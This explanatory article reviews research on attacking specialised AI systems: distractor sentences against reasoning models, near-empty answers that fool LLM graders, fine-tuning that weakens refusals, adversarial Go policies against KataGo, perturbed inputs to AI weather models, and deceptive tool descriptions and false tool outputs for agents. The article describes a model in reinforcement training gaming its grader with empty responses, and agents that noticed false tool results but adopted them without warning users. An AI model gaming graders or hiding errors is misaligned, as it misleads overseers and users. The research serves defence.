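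The remedy depends on finding the cue. *CausalFlip* (2026), a test of causal reasoning, pairs questions so that similar wording should point to the wrong answer. The paper found that models may still exploit leftover patterns in the phrasing, so it added a second phrasing of every question.

### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

An attacker would prefer a cue that works on any input. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) repeated a 2019 attack that put the same three negative words before each film review and cut a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 91 to 9 percent.

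In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for fixed sentences that make reasoning models fail at mathematics. Attacking a reasoning model directly is slow and expensive, so they began with DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model not trained for reasoning. For each of 1,618 problems that V3 could solve, another model proposed additions to the problem and revised them for up to 20 rounds. This produced a wrong answer for 574 problems, or 35 percent. About 20 percent of the successful additions also worked on the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. In manual checks, only 60 percent of the altered problems kept their original meaning.

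From the successes, they selected three sentences that could follow any problem: a piece of general financial advice, a fact about cats, and a question suggesting a wrong numerical answer. They added each to 225 new problems. R1's error rate was 1.5 percent without the sentences, and at least one of the three led to an error on 4.5 percent of problems. For a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, at least one led to an error on 8.0 percent of problems, 2.83 times that model's error rate without the sentences.

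The combined figures exaggerate the effect because they give the attacker three chances. If R1 made errors at random on 1.5 percent of attempts, three independent attempts without any distraction would produce at least one error on 4.4 percent of problems (1 − 0.985³). Errors that cluster on the same hard problems would add less, so this doesn't explain the whole result. The figures for single sentences are a better guide. The financial advice multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, the misleading question doubled it, and the fact about cats left it unchanged. With 225 problems, a rise from 1.5 to 3 percent is only three or four more errors.

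The sentences may be more useful for wasting an operator's money. With the altered prompts, 28 percent of R1's responses grew to more than 1.5 times their original length, as did 26 percent of responses from OpenAI's o1 and 17 percent from o3-mini. For the smaller model trained on R1's outputs, 15 percent of responses grew to more than four times their original length. Some of this growth may be ordinary variation between runs.

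### Graders that accept empty answers

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, and the grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a weakness in this method when a training run collapsed. The grader was given a question, a reference answer and the trained model's response, and judged whether the response matched the reference. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (short pieces of text) and contained only phrases that normally introduce a solution, but the grader kept marking them correct.

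Zhao and colleagues then gave ten nearly empty responses to a range of graders on five sets of questions. The responses were a blank space, single punctuation marks, and generic opening words or phrases in several languages. The table shows how often graders accepted them.

| Grader | Average | Highest for any response and question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
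| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned for grading | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned with added empty answers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, attributes rates as high as 80 to 90 percent to a group of models that includes the closed ones, but only open models reached such rates. A student or company submitting work to an automatic grader could still exploit a much lower rate. The attack needs no knowledge of the grader. Zhao and colleagues found more phrases by searching for ones with similar meanings.

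The last three rows of the table compare versions of one model, in which specialization reduced the weakness. Fine-tuning on 160,000 graded answers cut the average acceptance rate from 12.6 to 1.1 percent, although the fine-tuned grader also used a different prompt. Zhao and colleagues then added 20,000 examples consisting of only the first sentence of a solution, labeled as incorrect. None of these contained the ten test responses, yet the rate fell to 0.1 percent. Agreement with people also rose, from 0.80 for the original model to 0.90 for the final grader, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

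Simpler remedies were less reliable. Asking the grader to reason step by step and taking a majority vote of five attempts lowered the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8 to 50.9 percent, but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6 to 40.4 percent. Leaving the question out of the grader's prompt worked better, cutting Qwen2.5-72B's rate on grade-school arithmetic from 87.6 percent to zero, possibly because a grader given the question solves it and compares its own solution, instead of the response, with the reference. On general reasoning questions, where a grader often needs the question to judge the answer, the rate fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent.

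### One model before and after domain training

*Accidental Vulnerability* (Pandey, Simko and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, with fine-tuned copies of itself to test whether fine-tuning for a domain makes a model easier to attack. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies on law, cybersecurity, electrical engineering, general instructions and two collections of harmful answers. They used the same training method and settings for every copy and stopped training when the loss reached 1.3. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests hardly changed, so the copies had not simply become worse models.

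Pandey and colleagues then ran three automated attacks, each of which searches for text that makes the model comply with a harmful request. They also made harmful requests without an attack.

| Fine-tuning data | Number of examples | Average attack success | Success of direct requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.8% | 17.0% |
| General instructions | 52,002 | 20.4% | 17.5% |
| Engineering | 1,131 | 20.0% | 17.0% |
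| Law | 500 | 21.7% | 17.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 476 | 21.7% | 17.8% |
| Harmful answers, first set | 4,948 | 42.5% | 57.0% |
| Harmful answers, second set | 4,994 | 61.7% | 62.3% |

Domain training made the attacks only very slightly more successful. The largest increase for any single attack was from 13.8 to 18.8 percent, or four more successes in 80 requests, for both the law and the cybersecurity copies. Training on general instructions raised the average by 1.6 points, so little of the increase is specific to the domains. With one of the attacks, success on requests about cybercrime rose from 5 to 8 out of 16 in each of the law, engineering and cybersecurity copies. Pandey and colleagues repeated one attack on Qwen 2.5 7B and Falcon 7B, where domain training raised success by at most 1.2 points.

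They also looked for properties of the data that predict vulnerability, and found that attacks succeeded more often when the training data contained more toxic text. But the analysis used six datasets, two of them deliberately harmful, so it is weak evidence about ordinary legal or technical text.

Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, reported much larger effects. They mainly studied model compression, but also fine-tuned models on mathematics and programming. The models included Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, in "base" versions that only predict text and "chat" versions trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. In one test, the models judged whether described actions were morally wrong, with added instructions to disregard ethics. The table gives the percentage of immoral actions they called "not wrong".

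| Model | Before | After mathematics | After programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7 billion | 10.2% | 91.8% | 32.2% |
| Base, 13 billion | 22.3% | 31.1% | 42.2% |
| Chat, 7 billion | 45.1% | 99.4% | 89.9% |
| Chat, 13 billion | 38.3% | 90.1% | 84.1% |

Every figure rose, though by very different amounts. But this measure counts only immoral actions, so a model that called everything "not wrong" would score 100 percent even if the added instructions had no effect on it.

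Asante and colleagues also measured how far accuracy fell when an attacker changed words but largely kept the meaning. They tested models on judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether two questions are duplicates, and natural language inference. The four Llama 2 models and Qwen 2.5 7B gave 30 comparisons before and after fine-tuning. Accuracy fell more after fine-tuning in 22 of them and less in eight. The loss grew in all ten comparisons on sentiment, though in one by only 0.1 points, and in eight of ten on inference. On duplicate questions, it shrank in six of ten. After mathematics training, for example, the 13-billion-parameter base model's loss shrank from 37.5 to 6.8 points on duplicate questions but grew from 6.8 to 24.6 points on inference.

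The size of the loss also depends on accuracy without an attack, because a model that is only guessing has little accuracy to lose. The 7-billion-parameter base model lost 0.1 points on sentiment before fine-tuning and 34.5 after mathematics training. If fine-tuning also improved its accuracy on that task without an attack, that improvement accounts for some of the larger loss.

### New reliance or lost safety training

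An increase in successful attacks after fine-tuning has at least two possible explanations. The model may have come to rely on cues in the new data, or fine-tuning may have undone some of its safety training. Only the first involves the dependency that specializing for capability is thought to create.

Loss of safety training clearly explains the results from training on harmful answers. The model copies that Pandey and colleagues trained on such answers complied with more than half of direct requests, so an attacker hardly needed a special input. Ordinary domain training can also reduce refusals. When Asante and colleagues prompted models to reveal email addresses from a collection of real correspondence, the 7-billion-parameter chat model refused 77 percent of the time before fine-tuning, 59 percent after fine-tuning on programming and 34 percent after fine-tuning on mathematics. It still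 almost never produced a correct address, so the drop in refusals gave an attacker little practical benefit.

This explanation can't account for the base models' worse moral judgments under hostile instructions, because those models had no safety training to lose. They may instead have become more inclined to follow instructions. Asante and colleagues give the same reason for why the original chat models were easier to manipulate than the base models. A model that follows instructions more readily depends more on its prompt, part of which an attacker may control. But this is a broad dependence that developers partly want, rather than reliance on a few cues from mathematics or programming.

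Neither study shows that the fine-tuned models rely on such cues. Researchers could test a legal model by asking it the same questions in legal and everyday language, before and after fine-tuning, and checking whether fine-tuning widens the gap in accuracy. Murray and colleagues came closest to this when they changed only the format of logic questions, but they compared Tülu 3 with Qwen2-7B, which differs from it in more than post-training data. Their retraining experiment is better evidence of cause. It traces the rejection of true claims to an imbalance in about 250 examples, which developers could correct without training the model less intensively.

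## Attacks on superhuman specialist systems

A fine-tuned language model keeps most of its general abilities, but a Go program never has any, because its developers train it from scratch to win at one game. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to download, plays well above the level of human professionals. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

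### How KataGo learns

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The Go program KataGo uses a neural network that takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible next move (the policy) and an estimated chance of winning (the value). Before each move, KataGo also searches by following promising moves and replies until it reaches a position it hasn't examined, applying the network there, and updating its estimates for the moves that led to it. Each repetition of this process is called a visit, and more visits usually mean stronger play.

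KataGo generates its training data by playing against itself. Training adjusts the network's policy to match the moves that the search favored and its value estimate to match who won. The improved network then improves the next round of searches. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single V100 GPU.

### An opponent trained to beat one program

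The attacker in this threat model is an ordinary player who can only place stones or pass. During training, the attacker can also run KataGo's network on any position but cannot see its weights. This access is realistic for any program that people can run on their own computers.

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary network in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The method resembles KataGo's own training, with two main differences. The adversary learns only from its own moves, so it doesn't learn to imitate its opponent. And when its search reaches KataGo's turn, it takes the reply from KataGo's policy, so it plans against this particular opponent. The adversary started with random weights and would have lost every game against the full program, so it first played early versions of KataGo, then later ones, and finally the strongest network with increasing amounts of search.

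The first adversary took only 20 GPU-days to train. When KataGo played without search, the adversary won 99.9 percent of games by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and this adversary lost all 1,000 games against the modified program.

Wang and colleagues trained another adversary against the modified program, using 2,223 GPU-days, or about 14 percent of KataGo's training compute. The adversary also beat the original KataGo, which lacked the added rule. It won all 1,000 games when KataGo did not search and 97.3 percent when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, at which they estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary won 82 percent of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move, and 72 percent when it used ten million.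 More search therefore helps KataGo, but ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary wins by forming a group of stones that KataGo surrounds, then surrounding KataGo's ring from the outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. For most of the game, its value output typically puts its chance of winning above 99 percent, and this often falls only one move before the adversary captures the whole ring.

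Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed the ring or broke it. The activity differed mainly in a few channels of one layer. A version of KataGo trained on such positions differed from the original in the same channels, which suggests that these channels are linked to the error.

Other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. These rates understate how widespread the weakness is, because the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of those of its actual opponent. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then used the strategy without a computer. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo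 bot on a public server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other players have since beaten Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai with the same strategy.

Yet the adversary is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. Wang and colleagues treat this as the sign of a real exploit, since an adversary that was simply better at Go would also beat the amateurs.

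### Why winning at self-play does not protect against a chosen opponent

Self-play does not expose every weakness in a Go program, even though the program trains against a strong opponent. In theory, idealized forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit. If the players alternated colors, a perfect player would score at least 50 percent against anyone, but KataGo scored less than 3 percent against the adversary at 4,096 visits. Real self-play falls short of the ideal because Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and the program learns only from those its own games reach.

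Suppose that a fraction p(s) of self-play games contain situation s, and that the program wins a fraction w(s) of them. If each game contains one situation, the program's average result is

sum over s of p(s) · w(s).

An opponent who can steer the game into any situation can hold the program's win rate to the smallest w(s), however rare that situation is in self-play. Suppose, as a made-up example, that rings appear in one game in 10,000 and the program loses all of those games. An opponent who can force a ring would then win every time, but correcting the error would raise the program's average win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, so training provides only a weak signal to correct it.

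Self-play can also hide an error when the situation does arise. Both sides use the same network, so if it wrongly rates one side's ring as safe, the other side will probably leave the ring alone. The ring then survives, and the result of the game appears to confirm the mistaken estimate.

Developers can add rare situations to the training data by starting games from chosen positions. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a version of KataGo built to study a famous Go problem. About 70 percent of its self-play games started from positions in that problem. The post lists large fights and unusual shapes as known weaknesses of Go programs. But this method only works if someone knows which positions to add.

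KataGo's published ratings have a similar limitation. KataGo's training site calculates them from games between KataGo networks and warns that this may inflate them slightly. The site uses a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but none was trained specifically to beat the network being rated.

### Three defenses

KataGo's developer responded to the attack in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of self-play games from positions with rings. The original adversary's win rate then fell steadily, and the adversary won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47 percent of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

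In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense on later versions of KataGo and tried two other defenses. They trained new adversaries against each defended program.

The first defense came from the KataGo project, which trained the network further and added more positions that online players had found. By the end of 2023, KataGo no longer lost to the original adversary. But a new adversary that also used rings won 65 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organization FAR.AI, reports that it won 27 percent at 65,536 visits. Another adversary exploited a different error, in which KataGo gives away two stones when a rule against repeating earlier positions prevents it from recapturing. KataGo's developer added examples of both attacks to the training data in February 2024, but an adversary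 using a larger, oblong ring still beat the May 2024 network.

For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. Each version of KataGo won more than 95 percent of games at 256 visits against the adversary it had trained against, and with enough search it also beat earlier adversaries. But it had not learned a general defense against rings. An attacker could still defeat it by slightly changing the ring's size or the stones inside it, which hardly matters to a human player.

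The third defense replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. Convolutional networks combine information from neighboring points layer by layer, and KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a transformer by self-play, and they estimate that it reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. The original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, beat it in 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits. Training the adversary further against the transformer produced a much stronger attack.

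| Defended program | New adversary | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
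| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary used less than 5 percent of the defended program's training compute, but it won only 4 percent of games once the program used 4,096 visits. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, if researchers can find ways to produce those attacks with less computing.

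KataGo has since adopted transformer networks, which the project describes as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier networks. It released its first official version to support them in July 2026 and began using them for self-play in August. Its strongest reliably rated network is now a transformer. The update log lists no tests of these networks against newly trained adversaries.

Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that switching to a transformer alone won't remove the weakness, but they trained theirs for only 563 GPU-days and didn't rule out that a much deeper one would do better. Another possibility is to combine transformers with convolutional networks. Ju, Wu and colleagues alternated transformer blocks with the residual blocks that Go networks usually use, to help the network recognize patterns that stretch across the board (*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer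 in Board Games*, 2024). Tseng and colleagues cite concurrent work in which a hybrid of this kind resisted a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but remained vulnerable.

### Attacks on AI weather models

AI weather models are also specialists. They learn from decades of weather records to predict the next state of the atmosphere from recent ones, and the best now make more accurate forecasts than traditional models, which simulate the physics. An attacker alters the measurements the model receives rather than playing against it.

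Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, attacked GenCast, a model developed by Google. Its input is two descriptions of the global atmosphere, 12 hours apart, each with more than five million values on a grid. The attack searches for changes δ to both inputs that minimize

A( f(Xₜ + δₜ, Xₜ₋₁ + δₜ₋₁) ).

Here X stands for the inputs, f is the forecast, and A measures how far the forecast is from what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants a forecast of a storm in London, for example, could set A to the negative of the lowest wind speed forecast around the city. For each variable, such as temperature, the attacker's changes must average zero and have a standard deviation below a limit.

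Imgrund and colleagues based this limit on the background error, the difference between a short-range forecast and the final estimate of the atmosphere after new observations arrive. They allowed the attack to increase noise by at most 0.25 percent of that error's standard deviation, which they argue is less than one of about 100 weather satellites contributes. Their abstract describes the attack as changing "less than 0.1 %" of the measurements. In the experiments, however, the percentage is a noise level, and the attack spreads its changes across the whole grid.

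The researchers chose 100 large population centers and random dates in 2022 and tried to create false forecasts of extreme weather two days ahead. An event counted as extreme if it exceeded a threshold based on the top 1 percent of deviations from normal.

| Variable | Average noise increase needed for a false extreme | Forecast change at the 0.25% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed, 12-hour average | About 0.08% | +30.7 m/s |
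| Temperature | About 0.08% | +24.6°C |
| Precipitation over 12 hours | Below 0.05% | +221 mm |

The attack could also hide real events. When Imgrund and colleagues altered the data from two and a half days before the peak of Cyclone Amphan in 2020, the forecast rain disappeared from the target region. A similar attack moved the forecast landfall of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans. A statistical test that assumed perfect knowledge of the normal noise detected only about 3 percent of the attacks on wind and temperature and 0.2 percent of those on precipitation.

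These results assume an attacker with full access to the model, which is plausible for now because developers publish the weights of many leading weather models. Without the weights, an attack might need 1,000 or more queries, which would take about 500 days if the system makes one forecast every 12 hours. The attacker must also be able to alter the grid, which weather agencies produce by combining satellite readings with other observations and an earlier forecast. Imgrund and colleagues did not test whether false readings from one satellite would produce the required changes in the combined grid. Forecasts are also updated continually, so the attacker might have to keep up the deception until someone acts on a false forecast.

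In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked FourCastNet, another AI weather model, again with full access. They altered the starting conditions so that the forecast for 24 hours ahead would resemble one for 120 hours ahead. Changing only surface temperature, one of the model's 20 variables, brought the global temperature forecast close to this target. When they changed the temperature only over South America, the forecast changed there but did not match the target well.

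They emphasize that these changes were smaller overall than random noise that FourCastNet tolerates. The global temperature attack was 0.565 times the size of the noise, and the regional one 0.105 times. But these overall figures make the attacks look subtler than they were, because the noise affected all 20 variables everywhere, while the attacks were concentrated in one. Averaged over the values it altered, the global attack was about 2.5 times as large as the noise (0.565 × √20). The regional attack covered only about 6 percent of the grid, and the same calculation, adjusted for that area, makes it about twice as large as the noise.

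### The model or the weather

Some of this sensitivity may come from the atmosphere itself. Weather is chaotic, so small differences in starting conditions can lead to very different outcomes, and an accurate model has to reproduce this. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) distinguishes physically plausible changes in the atmosphere from changes that exploit artifacts of a model. It puts adversarial attacks in the second group, but an attack could use both kinds of change.

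FourCastNet's tolerance of random noise is not conclusive. Its input has about 20.8 million values, so a random change typically has only about 1/4,600 of its length in any given direction (1/√20,800,000). An attacker can put the entire change in the direction in which it grows fastest. A physics-based model could therefore also tolerate random noise but be sensitive to a carefully chosen change.

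Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the altered data to a physics-based model. If it also predicted the false hurricane, the attack would have revealed a real sensitivity of the weather. If it didn't, the learned model would be at fault. To compare the models' overall vulnerability fairly, researchers would also need to search for the data changes that most damage the physics-based model's forecasts, because the original changes were designed to fool the learned model. Neither Imgrund and colleagues nor Arif and colleagues attacked a physics-based model.

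Some errors appear to be specific to the learned model. When Imgrund and colleagues suppressed the forecast of the 2006 European heat wave, GenCast predicted 5 to 10°C around the North Sea, which they call unnaturally mild. Producing a false extreme also took less noise near the equator, possibly because the grid points are farther apart there. But these observations don't show how much of the total effect comes from the model.

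Imgrund and colleagues suggest checking AI forecasts of extreme weather against a physics-based model. This check would fail if the attack fooled both models, and it would miss attacks that hide an extreme event, because no extreme forecast would prompt it. Disagreement between the models wouldn't prove tampering either, because AI models sometimes predict extreme events earlier and more accurately than physics-based ones.

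### Whether specialization is the cause

The Go attacks demonstrate every part of the original claim except that specialization caused the weakness. Testing that part would require a less specialized program that plays Go equally well, and none of these studies included one. Leela Zero and the vision transformer don't qualify because they also learned only Go, through self-play.

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, since the weakness remained when they replaced the convolutional network. They inferred this by elimination and did not test another training method. They mention several alternatives, including training against a varied population of opponents and methods that have worked in poker and the board game Stratego. A Go program trained in one of these ways would be just as specialized as KataGo. If it resisted new adversaries, the weakness would come from the range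 of opponents in training, and developers could fix it without making the program more general.

A Go program could in principle be both strong and robust, because a perfect Go strategy would be unexploitable. In Tsipras and colleagues' classification task, by contrast, high accuracy required fragile features.

KataGo's weakness changed as the program improved during training. Wang and colleagues found that an adversary able to beat the final network also did well against one from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against an even earlier one. An adversary that beat the earliest of these networks did poorly against the later two. These results don't show that further training made KataGo easier to exploit. Testing that would require training a new adversary against each version with the same amount of computing.

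A network's size may also matter. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes a small, heavily optimized network trained only for the standard board. The page warns that this network may be unusually weak, even for a Go network, in fights involving very large groups. The warning is an expectation, not a test result, and the page attributes the weakness to the network having too few layers to take in the whole board, rather than to its narrow training.

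A closer comparison may be possible for weather models. Arif and colleagues propose testing other models, including ClimaX, which its developers present as a general foundation model for weather and climate. Researchers could test whether broader training makes forecasts harder to manipulate by comparing ClimaX with FourCastNet at equal forecast accuracy and under the same limits on the attack. They would still have to account for differences in the models' designs and training data.

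## Experiments on agents that depend on tools

KataGo's errors come from its own network and search. An agent with tools can also go wrong because of text that someone else wrote. Such an agent is a language model running in a loop:

1. The developer lists the available tools and their descriptions in the model's prompt.
2. The model reads the user's request and writes a call to one of the tools, such as a weather service with the input "Oslo".
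3. Software outside the model runs the tool and adds its output to the prompt.
4. The model reads the output, then makes another call or answers the user.

The model receives only text at each step. It can't inspect a tool's code, and it often has no direct way to check whether the tool's output is true. A tool's author controls its description, and anyone who can alter the tool, or the web pages and data it uses, controls some of its output. The attackers in the experiments below only write misleading descriptions or supply false information, and don't use indirect prompt injection.

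### Influencing which tool the agent picks

Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ToolTweak*, studied a provider that competes in an online marketplace for tools and wants agents to choose its tool more often. The provider can change the tool's name and description, but not its inputs. The researchers took ten tasks, such as weather forecasting and email validation, with five real tools for each, and gave the agents 100 requests per task. If agents chose evenly, each tool would get 20 percent of the calls. An automated attack then revised one tool's name and description.

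| Model | Selected before the attack | After the attack | After the attack, with paraphrasing | After an attack adapted to paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2% | 81.6% | 48.6% | 59.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.0% | 73.6% | 63.3% | 67.9% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 32.7% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9% | 48.7% | 30.1% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 34.3% | 46.7% |
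| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 34.0% | 27.2% | 34.4% |

In the paraphrasing defense, a language model rewrites every tool description in neutral terms before the agent chooses. This helped with all six models, but an attacker who expected it regained some or all of the attack's lost effect. Sneh and colleagues also considered filtering out descriptions that a small language model finds improbable, but this would not work because the manipulated descriptions were on average slightly more predictable than the originals, and the two groups overlapped almost completely. The post-attack figures somewhat overstate the attack's effect because they use the best of several attempts for each tool, and an attempt can score best partly by chance.

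The harm in this setting is commercial, because the user still gets a working tool. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026) considers a more dangerous attacker, who publishes a tool that imitates a benign one but secretly does something harmful when an agent calls it. The attacker has no access to the target agent and prepares the tool's description by testing it on another model. When offered ten tools, four models not used in the preparation picked the malicious one 81.91 percent of the time on average, and GPT-5 had the highest rate, at 92.13 percent. On the model used in the preparation, the attack's success rate fell from about 88 percent with ten tools to about 80 percent with 20.

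An agent choosing at random between a tool and an equally suitable imitation would pick the imitation half the time, so even a harmless copy would have a high "success" rate. A harder test included three suitable benign tools alongside the malicious one. Random choice would pick the malicious tool 25 percent of the time, but the attack succeeded 75.88 percent of the time.

On one of the task sets, five detectors of malicious tools each flagged at most 4.25 percent of the manipulated descriptions. Dai and colleagues also asked people to rank six descriptions from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6). The manipulated descriptions had an average rank of 4.00, and the benign ones had an average of 4.03. The researchers built no working malicious tools, so the experiment ends when the agent chooses a tool.

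Any agent that chooses among unfamiliar tools has to rely on their descriptions to some degree. Neither experiment compared models with more and less training in tool use, so they don't show whether optimization increases this reliance.

### How often false results replace correct answers

An agent that picks an honest tool may still receive a false result. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with three tools and altered what the tools returned:

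- **Web search.** The agents answered 418 factual questions, and another model rewrote the search results to support a false answer. The plausible false answers were real values that had once been correct or were easy to confuse with the correct one, such as a former German chancellor instead of the current one.
- **Sub-agent.** The agents summarized documents by requesting a short summary of each from a second language model. Yang and colleagues replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one. For example, a summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models, said that it uses convolution instead of attention.
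- **Code executor.** The agents solved 300 arithmetic problems by running code. The tool multiplied or divided every number it printed by a factor of up to 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

The adoption rate is the share of cases in which an agent that received a false result used it in its final answer. The override rate is the same share among items that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

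| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The override rate is the fairer measure of overreliance because trusting a search tool is often sensible. An agent that doesn't know who won last month's election has no better evidence than the search results. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions from memory. After false search results, it gives the false answer to 70 questions, including all 40 that it couldn't answer. Its adoption rate is 70 percent, but its override rate is 50 percent because it changed only 30 of the 60 answers it knew.

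Even the override rate counts some sensible behavior. A model that remembers a minister's name may reasonably assume that someone else now holds the office. But the override rate for search was above 50 percent even for facts that never change. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading false search results. Arithmetic doesn't change either. The four GPT models solved 85 to 94 percent of the arithmetic problems on their own, but had override rates of 49 to 60 percent with the code executor.

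The agents adopted less plausible errors less often. They adopted invented names and absurd numbers from search results 36.9 percent of the time, and answers that belonged to unrelated questions 12.6 percent of the time. One altered result gave "11" as the German chancellor. When the code executor's numbers were wrong by a factor of 2 to 101, agents adopted them 24.5 percent of the time.

These tests assume a powerful attacker. The editing removed every mention of the correct answer that the researchers' software could detect, so another search would not have revealed it. An attacker who controls a single web page would have to compete with accurate pages. The tampering with the code executor, however, was easy to detect because it changed every number by the same factor. An agent could have exposed it by computing 1 + 1.

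### Larger models and reasoning models

Yang and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the same family. They also tested two Qwen models with and without a reasoning mode. These are some of the override rates:

| Model | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 12 billion parameters | 69.8% | 49.0% | 14.9% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 48.6% | 14.1% | 14.9% |
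| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 74.9% | 33.0% | 55.5% |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | 69.6% | 14.4% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 75.2% | 21.5% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion, reasoning | 38.5% | 24.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 66.4% | 21.4% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion, reasoning | 44.1% | 22.7% | 17.0% |

Larger models usually resisted false results better, but the larger GPT-OSS model did slightly worse with the code executor. Reasoning lowered the override rates for search and code by about a third to a half, but slightly raised those for the sub-agent. The comparison is rough because each model's override rate covers only the items that model can answer by itself, so a model that can answer more items is tested on harder ones.

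Four frontier models took a smaller search test of 90 questions. Their override rates were 33.3 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 34.9 percent for Grok 4.6, 36.5 percent for GPT-5.4 and 40.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. These figures are too uncertain to rank the models. The 95 percent interval for Claude Sonnet 5, for example, is 13.6 to 54.5 percent. The figures are also based on one attempt without the tool instead of three.

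False tool results also overrode correct answers in more realistic tasks. When six models had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation, their accuracy fell from above 98 percent with correct results to between 20 and 26 percent when both tools returned false ones. The highest override rate, 91.9 percent, came from questions about long documents that the agent knew only through a sub-agent's report. But the questions had four options and the models averaged only 40.3 percent without the report, so some of the correct answers they gave up were probably guesses, which it is sensible to abandon after reading a report.

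### Agents that notice the error

Some agents adopted false results even though they had noticed a problem. In the code tests, the two Qwen reasoning models mentioned a conflict in 88 and 96 percent of the runs in which they went on to adopt a false number. These figures may be too high because they include remarks about matters such as rounding and formatting. The models also wrote down the correct value in 73 and 64 percent of these runs. Across the search and code tests, agents warned the user about the tool in only 4.2 percent of the answers that contained a false result, or 1.5 percent without Muse Glimmer, an unusually cautious model.

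In a comparison of six models, agents adopted 40.2 percent of the false numbers from the code executor, but only 1.8 percent when the user supplied the same outputs in the prompt. For false search results, the corresponding rates were similar, at 75.4 and 77.4 percent. The agents may have been more likely to accept a calculation because they had requested it, but the two conditions also differed in whether the agent had a tool and in how the exchange was structured.

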